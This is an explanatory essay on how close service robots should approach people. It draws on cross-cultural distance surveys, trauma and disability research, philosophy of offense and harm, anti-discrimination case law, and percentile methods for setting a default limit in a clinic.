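*Cultural differences in how an engagement-seeking robot should approach a group of people* describes a 2014 online survey in which Joosse, Poppe and colleagues asked 181 people in China, the United States and Argentina how a robot should approach a small group. Respondents generally wanted the robot to stay out of people's intimate zone. Chinese respondents accepted closer approaches than Americans did, and the Argentinians' ratings resembled the Americans'.

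The order was different in the 42-country survey, where Argentinians let human strangers come closest, at 77 centimeters, followed by Americans at 95 and Chinese at 115. The Chinese respondents wanted more room than the Americans from a human stranger but less from a robot. The mismatch may mean little, since the 181 people were divided among three countries and the two surveys used different questions. But it is a reason for caution about programming a country's preferred distance between people into a robot.

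*My Telepresence, My Culture?* (2018) supports the idea that human habits carry over to robots, at least in one situation. In an online simulation, 774 people in the United States and India steered a telepresence robot, a machine through which a distant person can move around and talk. The two groups kept different distances from the people they met, consistent with earlier research on face-to-face encounters. The experiment measured how close operators chose to drive, not how close the people they approached would like them to be. A nurse who steers a robot through a ward in another country may keep the distance that the nurse, rather than the patients, considers polite.

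The most recent comparison, *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (Zeng, Fechner and colleagues, 2026), concerns bystanders. The researchers showed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan a picture of a cleaning robot about a meter long and a meter high, with a short description of meeting it. For the main question, respondents rated from 1 to 7 whether they would accept such robots in their city, and the average was 5.74 in Germany and 5.44 in Japan.

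Germans scored 0.30 higher on average than Japanese people, the reverse of what Japan's popular image as a country that loves robots would suggest, but the difference is too small to mean much. The standard deviations within the two countries were 1.52 and 1.25, several times the gap between the averages. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen German would give a higher score than a randomly chosen Japanese person only about 56 percent of the time. The result also only just reached statistical significance, and it was one of 21 comparisons, of which about one would be expected to do so by chance alone.

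The two groups differed more clearly on other questions. Japanese respondents reported more fear of the robot (2.77 against 2.21), more physical threat (3.27 against 2.52) and more emotional threat (3.19 against 2.38). But the two countries hardly differed on the discomfort scale, at 2.36 and 2.24, so the result depends on the question, as it did with the ratings of Bosch's robots.

Zeng and colleagues also used an algorithm to estimate, from statistical patterns in the answers, which attitudes influence others. What people thought others would approve of mattered equally for acceptance in both countries. Beyond that, acceptance in Germany depended directly on whether people found the robot useful and interesting and whether it made them angry, while in Japan it depended on trust, surprise and fear. Discomfort lowered acceptance only among the Japanese respondents. If that is right, a German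 city could record high acceptance even though some of the people who accepted the robot were uncomfortable with it and tolerated it because it was useful.

These causal claims are much less certain than the averages. The researchers surveyed each person once, about one picture, and ran no experiment, so the inferred direction of influence depends on the algorithm's assumptions. No participant met a robot or chose a distance.

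### Trauma, autism and disability

Some differences in comfort distance are linked to personal history rather than nationality, and that history isn't visible from across a room. PsyPost's *People with a history of child maltreatment prefer larger social distances* describes an online experiment in which adults from 43 countries pressed a button to stop an approaching on-screen friend or stranger. People who had been mistreated as children stopped the figure farther away, even when it represented a friend.

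The researchers recruited participants through social media, online platforms and personal contacts, so the sample doesn't represent any country's population. Still, the finding suggests that familiarity won't remove everyone's need for space. A robot can't tell what a person's childhood was like, and having a receptionist ask about it to choose the right setting would do more harm than the robot would.

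Studies conflict on whether autistic people prefer more or less personal space than others. In *Personal Space Regulation in Childhood Autism Spectrum Disorders*, Gessaroli, Santelli and colleagues (2013) used a stop-distance test in which an unfamiliar adult approached. Autistic children wanted more room than other children. After a short activity with the adult, the other children let the adult come closer, but the autistic children didn't. But in *Reduced Personal Space in Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Asada, Tojo and colleagues (2016) found that autistic participants chose shorter distances than the comparison group, both from a person and from a coat rack.

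The two experiments differed in their participants and procedures, and each result may be right for the people it came from. The evidence doesn't settle whether an "autism setting" should bring a robot closer or keep it farther away. The first experiment also raises the possibility that some people don't relax after a friendly encounter. A robot that comes a little closer on each visit would suit its other patients but gradually crowd these people.

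Physical disability is almost absent from the large comparisons. Sorokowska and colleagues asked their respondents only for age and sex, so their data can't show whether blind people or wheelchair users want more space than others. Zeng and colleagues also describe their participants by age and sex. Even a survey that asked about disability would miss some physical constraints. A wheelchair user needs a certain amount of floor to turn around, whether or not the robot bothers them, and a meter-high robot reaches the chest or face of someone sitting down. The right limit for these patients depends on geometry as well as comfort, and designers can measure the geometry directly.

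### What a group reveals about one person

Suppose that a robot knows which of two groups each person belongs to, and nothing else about them. How often would it be right to guess that the person from the group with the larger average wants more room? If both groups have the same bell-shaped spread σ, and their averages differ by Δ, the probability is

*P* = Φ(Δ / (σ√2))

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a certain number of standard deviations. A difference of zero gives 50 percent, which is no better than tossing a coin. The table uses the 42-country survey's distances from strangers and the estimate of 40 centimeters for σ.

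| Groups compared | Difference between averages | Chance that the guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70-year-olds and 20-year-olds | 1.5 cm | 51% |
| Women and men | 3.7 cm | 53% |
| Two typical countries | 15 cm | 60% |
| Turkey and the United States | 27 cm | 69% |
| Romania and Argentina | 57 cm | 84% |

If the real spread is 30 centimeters instead of 40, the chance for two typical countries rises to 64 percent, but the chance for sex and age hardly changes. A robot that kept farther from women than from men would therefore treat people differently because of their sex while gaining almost no accuracy.

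Country is more useful for choosing the limit for a place than for guessing what one person wants. On the same assumptions, a single worldwide limit of about 157 centimeters would respect the wishes of roughly 90 percent of people overall, but only about 80 percent in Turkey, compared with 96 percent in Ukraine. A manufacturer could reduce this gap by setting a larger limit in Turkey, without inferring anything about any individual. The case for setting a robot's behavior by country is even stronger for the side on which it passes people. Keeping to the right in Germany and to the left in Japan works because walkers expect it of one another, and a visitor who would rather pass on the other side usually goes along with everyone else.

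For a particular patient, however, knowing the country only reduces the typical error in the robot's guess from about 42 centimeters to 40. Asking the patient works much better. In Welsch and colleagues' repeated stop-distance tests, the first result explained 72 to 88 percent of the variation in the second, while country explained about 10 percent of the variation in the survey. Patients may be less consistent with a robot than those students were with a stranger, and their answers may change from month to month. Even so, a clinic would learn more from letting each patient stop the robot once than from knowing their nationality, age and sex.

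## Deciding which discomforts should restrict a robot

Letting each patient stop the robot once would show a clinic how much room each one wants, but not why. The reason matters a great deal when giving one patient more room makes another wait for medicine or keeps a nurse from doing her job. If the clinic can give the room without burdening anyone, it hardly needs to know the reason.

### Four kinds of discomfort

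People may complain that a robot is "too close" because they fear injury, because it is intruding on their body, because it has broken a custom, or because they dislike somebody else.

| Kind of discomfort | Example | A change that would probably remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of injury | A robot rolls quickly toward a man who has just had a hip operation and can't step aside | A slower approach |
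| Intrusion on the body | A robot reaches across a woman's lap to put a cup on the table beside her | Asking her permission |
| Offense at a breach of custom | A robot drives over the mat on which a visitor is praying | A route around the mat |
| Dislike of other people | A patient sends away a video robot when the nurse on its screen is Black, but not when she is white | A different nurse |

A clinic can often identify the kind of discomfort by changing one thing at a time. If a patient still objects after the robot slows down, asks permission and takes another route, but stops objecting when a different nurse appears on the screen, the patient was probably objecting to the first nurse rather than to the robot's distance.

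Fear deserves attention even when it is mistaken. The man with the new hip can't tell how good the robot's brakes are, and he may fall while trying to get out of its way.

Touch can intrude on a person's body even when it poses no danger. In a draft summary of US law on deliberate injuries, the American Law Institute (2015) judges unwanted touching by whether it offends "a reasonable sense of dignity." By that standard, a polite tap on the shoulder in a movie theater isn't offensive. It is less clear how people would take the same tap from a robot.

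### Harm and mere dislike

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and that distaste for what the adult does isn't enough. He compared someone who holds an opinion to the owner of a purse, and someone who is offended by that opinion to a thief who wants the purse. Both feel strongly about it, but only the owner has a claim. Mill also imagined a mostly Muslim country that banned everyone from eating pork. The majority's disgust would be sincere, but Mill thought the public had no business interfering with personal tastes.

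By this standard, fear of injury and unwanted contact are good reasons to limit a robot, but a patient's dislike of the nurse on the screen is no reason to remove her. Breaches of custom are harder to classify. Mill thought society could prohibit some acts in public because they violate good manners, even if they would be unobjectionable in private. His example was offenses against decency, which he declined to discuss further.

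Mill was defending people's freedom, and a robot has no freedom to defend. Its owner does, but Mill regarded trade as a social act that society may in principle regulate. A complaint too slight to justify punishing a person could therefore still justify sending a robot round the other side of a table. Mill's argument applies again when the restriction affects a person, such as a nurse who loses work or a patient who goes without medicine.

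Waldron (1987), in *Mill and the value of moral distress*, argues that Mill not only refused to count moral distress as a harm but also saw it as good. Mill believed that society progresses when people have to confront ways of life they disapprove of, so he must have valued the distress this causes. If a patient is upset to see the robot treat two husbands as a couple, the clinic has no reason to change the robot's behavior, and the patient might even learn something. The argument applies only to distress about what people consider immoral, and doesn't cover being startled by a robot, since that doesn't make anyone more broad-minded.

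### When offense is serious enough

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* (1973) that offense can sometimes justify a prohibition even when no one is harmed. In one of his examples, a naked passenger sits down near the front of a bus. The other passengers are in no danger, but they can't avoid acute embarrassment without getting off. Feinberg later compared offense to a nuisance such as a foul smell, because both take over people's attention and make it hard for them to get on with what they were doing (Simpson, *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, 2018).

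Almost anything offends somebody, so Feinberg needed ways to narrow this principle. According to the summary in Simester and von Hirsch's *Rethinking the Offense Principle* (2002), Feinberg's *Offense to Others* (1985) judged the seriousness of an offense partly by how strongly people feel it and how many of them do. A robot that drives across a prayer mat may cause lasting distress, while one that passes on the wrong side of a corridor probably causes brief irritation.

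Feinberg also asked how easily people could avoid the offense. Someone who dislikes the robot in a shopping mall can usually walk down another aisle. A clinic patient who leaves the waiting room may lose her place in line, so, like the passengers on the bus, she can't easily avoid the robot.

Consent also matters, because Feinberg gave less weight to offense that people encounter voluntarily. Customers who visit a café to watch its robot waiters have accepted that the robots will sometimes pass close to them, though not everything a robot might do. Patients come to a clinic because they need treatment, so their presence doesn't show that they agreed to meet a robot.

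On the other side, Feinberg weighed how important the offending conduct is to the person doing it and to society, and whether it could happen at another time or place. Bringing medicine is important, but bringing it by way of the prayer mat isn't if the robot has another route.

In the 1973 chapter, Feinberg set a stricter requirement, that offense must be a reaction we could expect from almost anyone, regardless of sect, race, age or sex. This stops a majority from suppressing harmless behavior it dislikes. But the few patients who can't back away from a robot may be the only ones who fear it, and their fear would not meet the requirement. The requirement makes sense for offense, but a designer should not apply it to fear of injury or intrusion on the body.

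Feinberg was also writing about criminal law, which can punish people for causing offense. He wanted the penalties to be light, comparable to a parking ticket according to Pomona College's *Feinberg on Offense Notes for April 5*. Making a robot drive two meters farther is an even lighter burden, so a clinic can reasonably respond to milder offense than a legislature could.

Simester and von Hirsch think Feinberg's tests are too permissive. They argue that if enough people found beggars sufficiently irritating, his method could justify banning begging, even when beggars have no other way to live. They would require a reason for objecting beyond mere dislike. A stranger's bright orange tie may annoy you, but he has no general duty to dress for your benefit. An insult does provide such a reason, because people have a claim not to be deliberately demeaned.

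Part of their argument depends on the fact that punishment condemns someone. Limiting a robot for a patient's comfort doesn't, so she shouldn't need to prove that the robot wronged her before it moves back. But suppose shoppers want a security robot to keep homeless people away from an entrance because they find the sight unpleasant. The shoppers' comfort would then restrict other people, so it is appropriate to demand a further reason.

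Simpson raises a different worry, that rules against causing offense may teach people to take offense more readily. He distinguishes an immediate "raw" reaction from a "processed" one, which comes from dwelling on what happened and what it meant. If a clinic announced that a robot shows disrespect whenever it passes between two people, patients who had barely noticed might begin to feel insulted. This is a conjecture about how people would respond, and it gives no reason to ignore raw reactions such as flinching. But it is a reason for the clinic to have the robot go around people without telling patients that passing between them is disrespectful.

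### Why stronger preferences don't always win

A designer might try to avoid these judgments by protecting whoever says they feel most strongly. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, argues that subjective standards, which rely only on the preferences of the people affected, often give the wrong answer about whose claim is more urgent. His example is a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man may want the monument more than food, but he has a weaker claim to other people's help with building it than he would have to their help with getting enough to eat.

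Suppose one patient would give up an hour of his day to keep the robot out of his favorite view, and a woman in a wheelchair would give up ten minutes to stop it from blocking her way to the toilet. If the clinic goes by strength of preference, it will side with the man. Most people would say the woman has the stronger claim, because reaching a toilet matters more than an unspoiled view. A planner that adds up people's discomfort ratings makes the same mistake, because the ratings measure how strongly people object, not what they stand to lose.

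However, Scanlon admits that the reasons for using objective criteria seem inconclusive and may be circular. Suppose somebody asks the clinic why the toilet matters more than the view. If the clinic answers that most people care more about toilets, it is relying on preferences again. If it answers that toilets meet a basic need, it has to explain what makes a need basic. A designer may also leave an unfamiliar need off the list of important ones. The clinic should therefore ask what is wrong when someone reacts strongly, even though the reaction doesn't settle whose claim comes first.

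In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting external preferences, which are preferences about what other people get. He distinguished these from personal preferences, which are about what people themselves have or do. If a policy counts external preferences, what somebody receives depends partly on how much others respect or like them.

Suppose a clinic has 60 patients from a higher caste and 40 from a lower one, and could make the lower-caste patients wait until last. The higher-caste patients would get their medicine at the same time either way. If the clinic counts only personal preferences, 40 patients oppose the change and nobody supports it. If all 60 higher-caste patients want the others to wait and the clinic counts this wish too, the change wins by 60 to 40, even though it affects only the 40.

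Dworkin also pointed out that a personal preference can conceal prejudice. A white student who wants white classmates has a preference about his own company, but that preference depends on his attitude to other people. Similarly, the patient who sends away the video robot may sincerely say that she only wants to feel comfortable during her own appointment.

H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied in 1979 that counting an external preference once isn't double counting, and that leaving it out means failing to count somebody's view. Excluding every external preference would also exclude kind ones about what others get, such as some patients' wish that the robot give wheelchair users more room. The clinic can still give wheelchair users that room, but it should do so because they need it, so that they don't have to depend on being popular with other patients.

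### Whether needing more space gives someone a claim to it

Philosophers use the phrase "expensive tastes" for preferences that take more resources than usual to satisfy. The usual example is a person who can't enjoy dinner without fine wine. A need for more space can make similar demands in a shared room. If one patient needs the robot to stay three meters away, the people sitting near her may have to fetch their own medicine.

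In two 1981 articles titled *What Is Equality?*, Dworkin argued that people with expensive tastes generally have no claim to a larger share of resources. He imagined a man, Louis, who sets out to acquire refined tastes and then needs more money than others to be equally satisfied. Dworkin thought it would be unfair for everyone else to pay for this. Disabilities are different because they leave a person with fewer resources to begin with. To work out how much help disabled people should get, Dworkin asked how much insurance people would buy if everyone had the same chance of becoming disabled. He also treated a craving as a kind of handicap if the person wished to be rid of it.

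The philosopher G. A. Cohen drew the line between bad luck and choice. In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989), he argued that an expensive taste can deserve compensation if a person couldn't have avoided acquiring it and can't reasonably get rid of it. He also described a man who can move his arms easily but suffers severe pain afterward, and thought the man plainly deserves medicine for the pain. A patient who can easily step aside for a robot but shakes for an hour afterward is in a similar position. Dworkin could reply that people would insure against such suffering too.

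Neither philosopher wrote about robots, but their arguments suggest when somebody has a claim to extra room at other people's expense.

| Source of the need | Dworkin | Cohen |
|---|---|---|
| Disability | Yes, as a lack of physical resources | Yes, as bad luck |
| Trauma | Probably, if the person would rather not have the fear | Yes, as bad luck |
| Religion | Not as compensation, since believers endorse the practice | Doubtful in 1989, more favorable later |
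| Habit | No, if the person is content with the habit | Only if the person couldn't avoid it and can't easily change |

In 1989 Cohen accepted that believers don't normally regard the burdens of their faith as bad luck, but he later changed his view. *Expensive Tastes Ride Again* (2004) argues that people can endorse a taste and still be unlucky that it is expensive to satisfy. A visitor who prays five times a day needn't regret his religion to think it unfortunate that the clinic's only quiet corner is on the robot's route. He may also have a claim to religious freedom that doesn't depend on compensation.

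The two philosophers disagree most clearly about habits. Cohen would take into account that someone who grew up where strangers stand far apart didn't choose that upbringing, while Dworkin would expect an adult who is happy with the habit to bear its consequences. The thesis *Offensive Conduct* takes a position between them, arguing for routinely considering natural and socially created vulnerabilities but protecting special cultural sensibilities only when there are special reasons.

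To apply Cohen's approach strictly, a clinic's staff would have to find out whether a patient's fear came from an assault, an illness or a comfortable childhood, and whether she had tried hard enough to overcome it. A clinic shouldn't collect that information. A better policy is to give people extra room without asking why, as long as this is only a small burden on others. If space runs short, the clinic can look for an arrangement that serves everybody, such as a different seat. It should compare patients' reasons only if that fails, and it should accept a patient's word that she has a medical need.

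### People who have learned to expect little space

Some people ask for too little. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wishes to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have used this idea to criticize judging people's lives by how satisfied they say they are, since people who have long been poor or mistreated may learn to be content with very little.

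A woman whose family always expected her to make room for men might let a robot come within 50 centimeters in a stop-distance test, while her brother stops it at 110. If the robot stores both numbers as personal limits, it will give her less space than her brother, as her family did, and the test results will seem to justify it. She may never complain, so a clinic using the robot will probably count her as satisfied.

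But another woman may let the robot come just as close because she likes robots. It would be insulting to assume that she doesn't know what she wants because of her sex or background. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns against treating people with adaptive preferences as incapable of making their own decisions.

The clinic can start the robot at the same distance from both women and let it come closer only if they invite it, so it doesn't have to decide which woman is which. Feinberg similarly proposed letting the state stop people who seem about to harm themselves for long enough to find out whether they are acting voluntarily. Keeping a robot back until it is invited closer is a much milder intervention. The clinic could also ask again from time to time, because somebody who has never had much room may not know whether she would like more.

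### Ellison v. Brady and the reasonable woman

Courts have long had to decide which discomforts count. *Ellison v. Brady* (1991), decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, concerned Kerry Ellison, a tax agent whose co-worker Sterling Gray had become infatuated with her. He gave her a note saying he had cried over her, then followed her into a hallway and demanded that she talk to him. She asked another man to tell Gray to leave her alone. Gray then mailed her a three-page letter about watching her and "experiencing" her from far away. Their employer moved him to another office but agreed to let him return after six months.

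The trial judge had called Gray's conduct "isolated and genuinely trivial." The appeals court disagreed and asked whether a reasonable woman would consider it severe or pervasive enough to create an abusive working environment. The majority argued that an apparently neutral standard tends to reflect men's experience. Women are much more likely to be sexually assaulted, so they have more reason to worry about what an obsessive admirer will do next. If the court had asked only whether Gray behaved as reasonable people do, it could have excused a form of harassment because many people engaged in it.

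The same question can reveal problems that a distance sensor misses. Suppose a security robot follows a woman through a parking garage at night, always three meters behind her. Its engineer may see nothing wrong, because it keeps well outside any normal comfort distance, but she sees that something has followed her to her car. The Ninth Circuit also held that conduct can be harassment even if the harasser means well, because the legal test is about the conduct's effects. That test suits robots, because people can feel threatened by a robot even if it has no intentions.

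The court used the standard of a reasonable woman so that employers wouldn't have to accommodate "the idiosyncratic concerns of the rare hyper-sensitive employee." A clinic needs a similar safeguard when it sets a limit for everyone. Otherwise, one patient who can't bear to have a robot in the building could end the service for all the others. But the court was deciding when an employer breaks the law, which is a harder question than whether a robot should stay away from one chair. An assault survivor whose fear is unusually strong may have a good claim to limit what the robot does around her, even if she has no claim to set the limit for everyone.

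Judge Albert Stephens dissented. He found the term "reasonable woman" ambiguous and thought the law called for a standard that applied to everyone, such as the perspective of the victim or target. He argued that men can understand how conduct affects women, and that a man and a woman might complain about the same workplace. He also objected that the majority had required no evidence about how men's and women's views differ, and worried that focusing on the victim would put her on trial instead of the person she accused.

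The *Ellison* majority acknowledged that women's views vary widely and that some women would be offended by conduct its standard didn't cover. It also expected the standard to change as the views of reasonable women changed. Since women and men in the 42-country survey wanted almost the same distance from strangers, designers shouldn't use *Ellison* to justify a separate distance for women. They can use it as a reason to ask women what a robot's movement would mean to them.

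In *Oncale v. Sundowner* (1998), the US Supreme Court asked how a reasonable person in the plaintiff's position would judge the conduct, considering all the circumstances. This test answers much of Stephens's objection and works well for robots. Being alone at night, sitting in a wheelchair and being unable to leave are all circumstances that a designer can consider without claiming to know how every woman or every disabled person feels.

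### Diaz v. Pan Am and customers' preferences

In 1967 Celio Diaz applied to be a flight attendant with Pan American Airways, which turned him down because it hired only women for the job. US law allowed hiring by sex only where this was "reasonably necessary to the normal operation" of a business. The trial judge ruled for the airline. He found that passengers overwhelmingly preferred women, and he accepted a psychiatrist's evidence that women were better at meeting passengers' psychological needs in an airplane cabin.

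In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways, Inc.* (1971), the Fifth Circuit appeals court reversed that ruling without disputing the evidence about what passengers wanted. The judges reasoned that an airline's primary function is to carry people safely and that soothing service is tangential to it. Pan Am already had 283 male stewards on some of its foreign flights. The airline could consider whether each applicant was good at reassuring people, but it couldn't exclude all men just because most might be worse at it. The law was meant to overcome customers' prejudices, so those prejudices couldn't justify an exception to it.

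The patient who sends away the Black nurse's video robot is like Pan Am's passengers. Even if careful measurement confirmed that she, or even most of the clinic's patients, felt less comfortable with this nurse, the clinic shouldn't take the nurse off the schedule, because it can provide medical care without doing so.

The Pan Am case is less useful when a preference excludes nobody. Satisfying Pan Am's passengers meant denying jobs to men who wanted them. A patient who keeps a robot two meters away may harm nobody, and she is free to dislike robots as much as she wants.

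The decision has two weaknesses as a model. First, the Fifth Circuit would consider customers' preferences if a company couldn't otherwise perform its primary function. If enough patients refused medicine from a Black nurse, a clinic might claim that it couldn't do its job, so prejudice would be more likely to prevail the more stubbornly people held it. Second, the result depends on how a court describes that function. Reassuring people may be tangential to an airline's function, but it is a large part of the work in a nursing home.

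Courts have been more willing to protect bodily privacy than customer preference. *Same-Sex Privacy and the Limits of Antidiscrimination Law* (Kapczynski, 2003) quotes one court's view that an invasion of privacy, unlike customer preference, can justify hiring by sex. The article also quotes a warning that rules about who may see whom naked may come from stereotypes. The EEOC, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, distinguishes legitimate concerns about bodily privacy from preferences or stereotypes.

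The line between privacy and customer preference isn't always clear. In *Backus v. Baptist Medical Ctr* (1981), the Eastern District of Arkansas allowed a hospital to exclude male nurses from labor and delivery because of patients' privacy, but it also mentioned that dissatisfied patients might go elsewhere. That sounds very much like the customer preference that *Diaz* rejected. (A higher court later vacated *Backus* because the case had become moot.) In the District of Arizona's *Olsen v. Marriott Intern., Inc* (1999), a hotel offered expert evidence that survivors of sexual abuse should be able to choose the sex of their massage therapist. The judge found this unhelpful because the hotel had based its defense on privacy rather than choice. A hotel can let each client choose a female therapist without refusing to hire men.

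Some preferences that mention race may also deserve consideration. Flake (2023) argues that patients of color benefit significantly from having doctors of their own race, and that providers with too few such doctors should sometimes be able to consider race in hiring, though US law has no exception for race like the one Pan Am tried to use for sex. If Flake is right about the benefits, a patient who asks for the doctor on the robot's screen to be of her own race may be trying to get better care. A clinic could take her request seriously and still refuse one made out of contempt.

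### Whether local custom should decide

A manufacturer might prefer to leave all of this to local custom. No distance is polite in itself, and an engineer in one country has little right to tell people in another how far apart to stand. Relativists argue that right and wrong in such matters depend on a society's own norms, so a robot should do what local people do.

Following local custom seems wrong when the custom gives some people less room than others. In parts of southern India, custom once required members of lower castes to keep a set number of paces away from Brahmins, so they had to get out of the way when a Brahmin used the road. Elsewhere, men expect women to step aside for them. A robot that followed these customs would cut in front of women and make lower-caste patients wait for everyone else to pass. It could learn these customs from watching pedestrians, even if nobody intended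 it to.

Universalists hold that some standards apply everywhere, including one against treating people as inferior because of their sex or birth. They can point out that the people a custom disadvantages often reject it. India's constitution abolished untouchability in 1950, so a manufacturer that programmed robots there to keep different distances from people of different castes would be putting custom above Indian law. The person who describes a local custom to a foreign company may also benefit from it.

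Relativism doesn't show that outsiders should defer to local custom. As Bernard Williams argued in *Morality* (1972), people who move from "right means right for a given society" to "nobody should interfere with another society" have stopped being relativists, because they treat noninterference as a rule for everyone.

The universalist position is risky too, because designers may mistake their own habits for universal standards. If women in some town want a separate waiting area, a foreign engineer shouldn't assume they want it only because they are oppressed. Mill detested polygamy, but he denied that outsiders had a right to suppress it by force in a distant community whose members hadn't asked for help and were free to leave. His objection doesn't apply to a company that refuses to build caste distances into its robot, because the company isn't forcing anybody.

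Much of the disagreement disappears if local custom determines what a distance means and a universal standard determines what the robot may use it to express. Simester and von Hirsch take a similar view of insults. Local convention determines which words or gestures are insulting, but an insult is wrong because it demeans someone. A designer can therefore accept that passing in front of an elder is rude in one town and normal in the next, and still refuse to let the robot treat half the residents of either town rudely.

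A simple way to examine a custom is to imagine the people it affects trading places. Walkers who keep to the right can all trade places, and the rule treats them the same as before. If a Brahmin and a lower-caste patient trade places, the caste rule gives the Brahmin less room, and its defenders would object. Some unequal rules pass a fairer version of this test. For example, a rule that gives wheelchair users extra space would give the same space to anyone who came to need a wheelchair.

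### A test for designers

A designer who receives a complaint about a robot, or a request for more room, could ask these questions in order:

1. **Would the discomfort disappear if only the identity of another person changed?** If so, don't change how the robot treats that person or what work they may do. Requests about bodily privacy, trauma or better care can still justify a choice that applies only to the person asking.
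2. **Does the person fear injury, or is the robot intruding on their body?** If so, slow it down or move it back. It doesn't matter how few people feel the same way, or whether the robot is actually safe.
3. **Can the robot give the person what they want at little cost to anyone else?** If so, do it without asking for a reason.
4. **If others would bear a real cost, how strong is the claim?** Consider how serious the discomfort is, whether the person can avoid the robot, whether they agreed to meet it, and what the others would lose. Give more weight to disability and trauma than to habit, and look for a route or seat that suits everyone.
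5. **Would the resulting rule give some people less room because they have learned not to ask for it, or because custom ranks them lower?** If so, start everyone at the same distance, and let the robot come closer only when someone invites it.

Under the second question, the robot slows down for the man with the new hip, even if he is the only patient who is afraid. Under the third, it takes a detour around the visitor on the prayer mat. If the only other route is blocked and the robot is carrying urgent medicine, his request is considered under the fourth question, and the staff might carry the medicine themselves. The patient's objection to the nurse on the screen fails at the first question, however uncomfortable she is.

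## Setting one cautious limit for everyone

A robot entering a waiting room for the first time has no complaints or requests to go by, but it still has to stop at some distance from people. The simplest answer is a conservative default, one limit that suits most people. The designer then has to decide how many people count as "most" and whose preferred distances to measure.

### The percentile method

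The percentile method has three steps. The designer collects comfort distances with a stop-distance test, chooses a coverage level such as 80 percent, and takes the distance that covers that share of the people tested. If *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose comfort distance is *x* or shorter, the limit for a coverage of *q* is

*L* = *F*⁻¹(*q*)

With 41 participants, the designer sorts the distances from shortest to longest and takes the 33rd as the limit. The robot will then come too close to the eight people who wanted more room. The limit would be the same whether those eight wanted another five centimeters or another two meters, because coverage measures only how many people the robot crowds.

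A higher coverage level makes the limit depend on fewer people. At 95 percent, only two of the 41 participants have distances beyond the limit. At 99 percent, the limit falls between the two longest distances, so one unusually nervous participant can change the limit for everyone.

Even a distance that suits 80 percent of the population will often leave someone uncomfortable, because a robot usually passes more than one person. If it passes 20 people at that distance, it will make four of them uncomfortable on average, and the chance that all 20 are comfortable is about 1 percent. At a distance that suits 99 percent, that chance rises to 82 percent.

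There is a formula for choosing the coverage level. Suppose that each centimeter too near does *a* units of harm to a person and each centimeter too far does *b*. Moving the limit out by a centimeter spares *a* for everyone the robot was crowding and costs *b* for everyone else. Total harm is lowest when these balance, which happens at

*q* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The students in Welsch and colleagues' study minded being a centimeter too near about three times as much as being a centimeter too far, which justifies a limit that covers about 75 percent of people. A limit that covers 80 percent would be justified if being too near were four times as bad as being too far, and one that covers 95 percent if it were 19 times as bad.

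Like a planner that adds up everyone's discomfort, the formula lets a small convenience for many people outweigh a fright for a few. But designers who use it have to state how much worse they think a fright is than losing that convenience, a judgment they would make implicitly if they simply picked 80 percent.

### CALM and the robot that lowers its arms

Gao and colleagues applied the percentile method to a humanoid robot 1.18 meters tall. Their Configuration-Aware Limit Model (CALM) gives a separate limit for each position of the robot's arms. All 41 participants stopped the robot in four postures, once in a narrow room and once in a wider one. The participants came from one university community and were 24.7 years old on average, and 27 had never interacted with a physical robot before.

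| Arm posture | Reach beyond the chest | Average stopping distance (narrow room, wide room) | Limit for 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging down | 0 cm | 62 cm, 66 cm | 88 cm |
| Bent | 25 cm | 68 cm, 76 cm | 118 cm |
| Partly extended | 35 cm | 76 cm, 79 cm | 126 cm |
| Straight out | 45 cm | 98 cm, 98 cm | 147 cm |

The limits combine the results from both rooms. They are well above the averages, by almost 50 centimeters when the arms are straight out.

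Arm length accounts for some of the difference between postures, because the researchers measured distance from the center of the robot. Straight arms added 45 centimeters of reach, but participants stopped the robot only 31 to 36 centimeters farther away on average. So the robot's outstretched hands ended up closer to participants than its chest did when its arms hung down. Gao and colleagues can't tell whether people were judging the distance to the chest, the hands or the robot as a whole.

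They then calculated what the limits would mean for a robot that starts 3.5 meters away with its arms straight out and has to get within 110 centimeters of a person. If the robot ignores its posture and uses the 88-centimeter limit, it gets there, but about 36 percent of people would have wanted to stop it by then. If it follows the limit for straight arms, it stops at 147 centimeters, short of its goal. If it stops there, lowers its arms and then continues, it reaches 110 centimeters, where only about 8 percent would have wanted to stop it.

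The researchers repeated this calculation for 17 goals between 80 and 160 centimeters. A robot that kept its arms out reached three of them, while one that could lower its arms reached ten. Five of the latter's seven failures resulted from the software's penalty for changing posture rather than from people's comfort. In those cases, the robot stopped short of the goal instead of changing posture. Without the penalty, it could have reached 15 of the 17 goals.

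The paper's most useful result is that the robot can do its job within the same limit once it lowers its arms. If the arms stay out, someone has to choose between crowding more people and failing to do the job. Designers should try changing the robot before deciding whose comfort to sacrifice.

The result comes from a calculation, though, and no participant watched the robot stop and lower its arms, which might itself be startling. A robot with its arms at its sides also can't hold out a cup, so a medicine robot would need something such as a tray on its chest. The limit covers 80 percent of a small group of mostly young people with good eyesight. Gao and colleagues say nobody should use it to run real robots until researchers have validated it with other populations, robots and places.

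### A clinic with two groups of patients

Problems can arise even when a sample represents everyone. In an invented clinic, 90 percent of patients belong to group A, whose comfort distances average 80 centimeters. The other 10 percent belong to group B, whose distances average 120 centimeters, perhaps because many use wheelchairs or have been assaulted. In both groups, the distances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 centimeters. The robot has to come within 110 centimeters to hand over a cup.

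| Limit | Coverage of all patients | Coverage of group A | Coverage of group B | Can the robot hand over a cup? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 cm | 80% | 87% | 19% | Yes |
| 110 cm | 87% | 93% | 31% | Just |
| 120 cm | 93% | 98% | 50% | No |
| 137 cm | 98% | 99.8% | 80% | No |

If the clinic asks for 80 percent coverage of all its patients, the limit is about 102 centimeters. The clinic could truthfully say that its robot respects the wishes of 80 percent of patients, even though the robot comes too close for four in five patients in group B. Even 93 percent overall coverage would leave half of group B uncomfortable.

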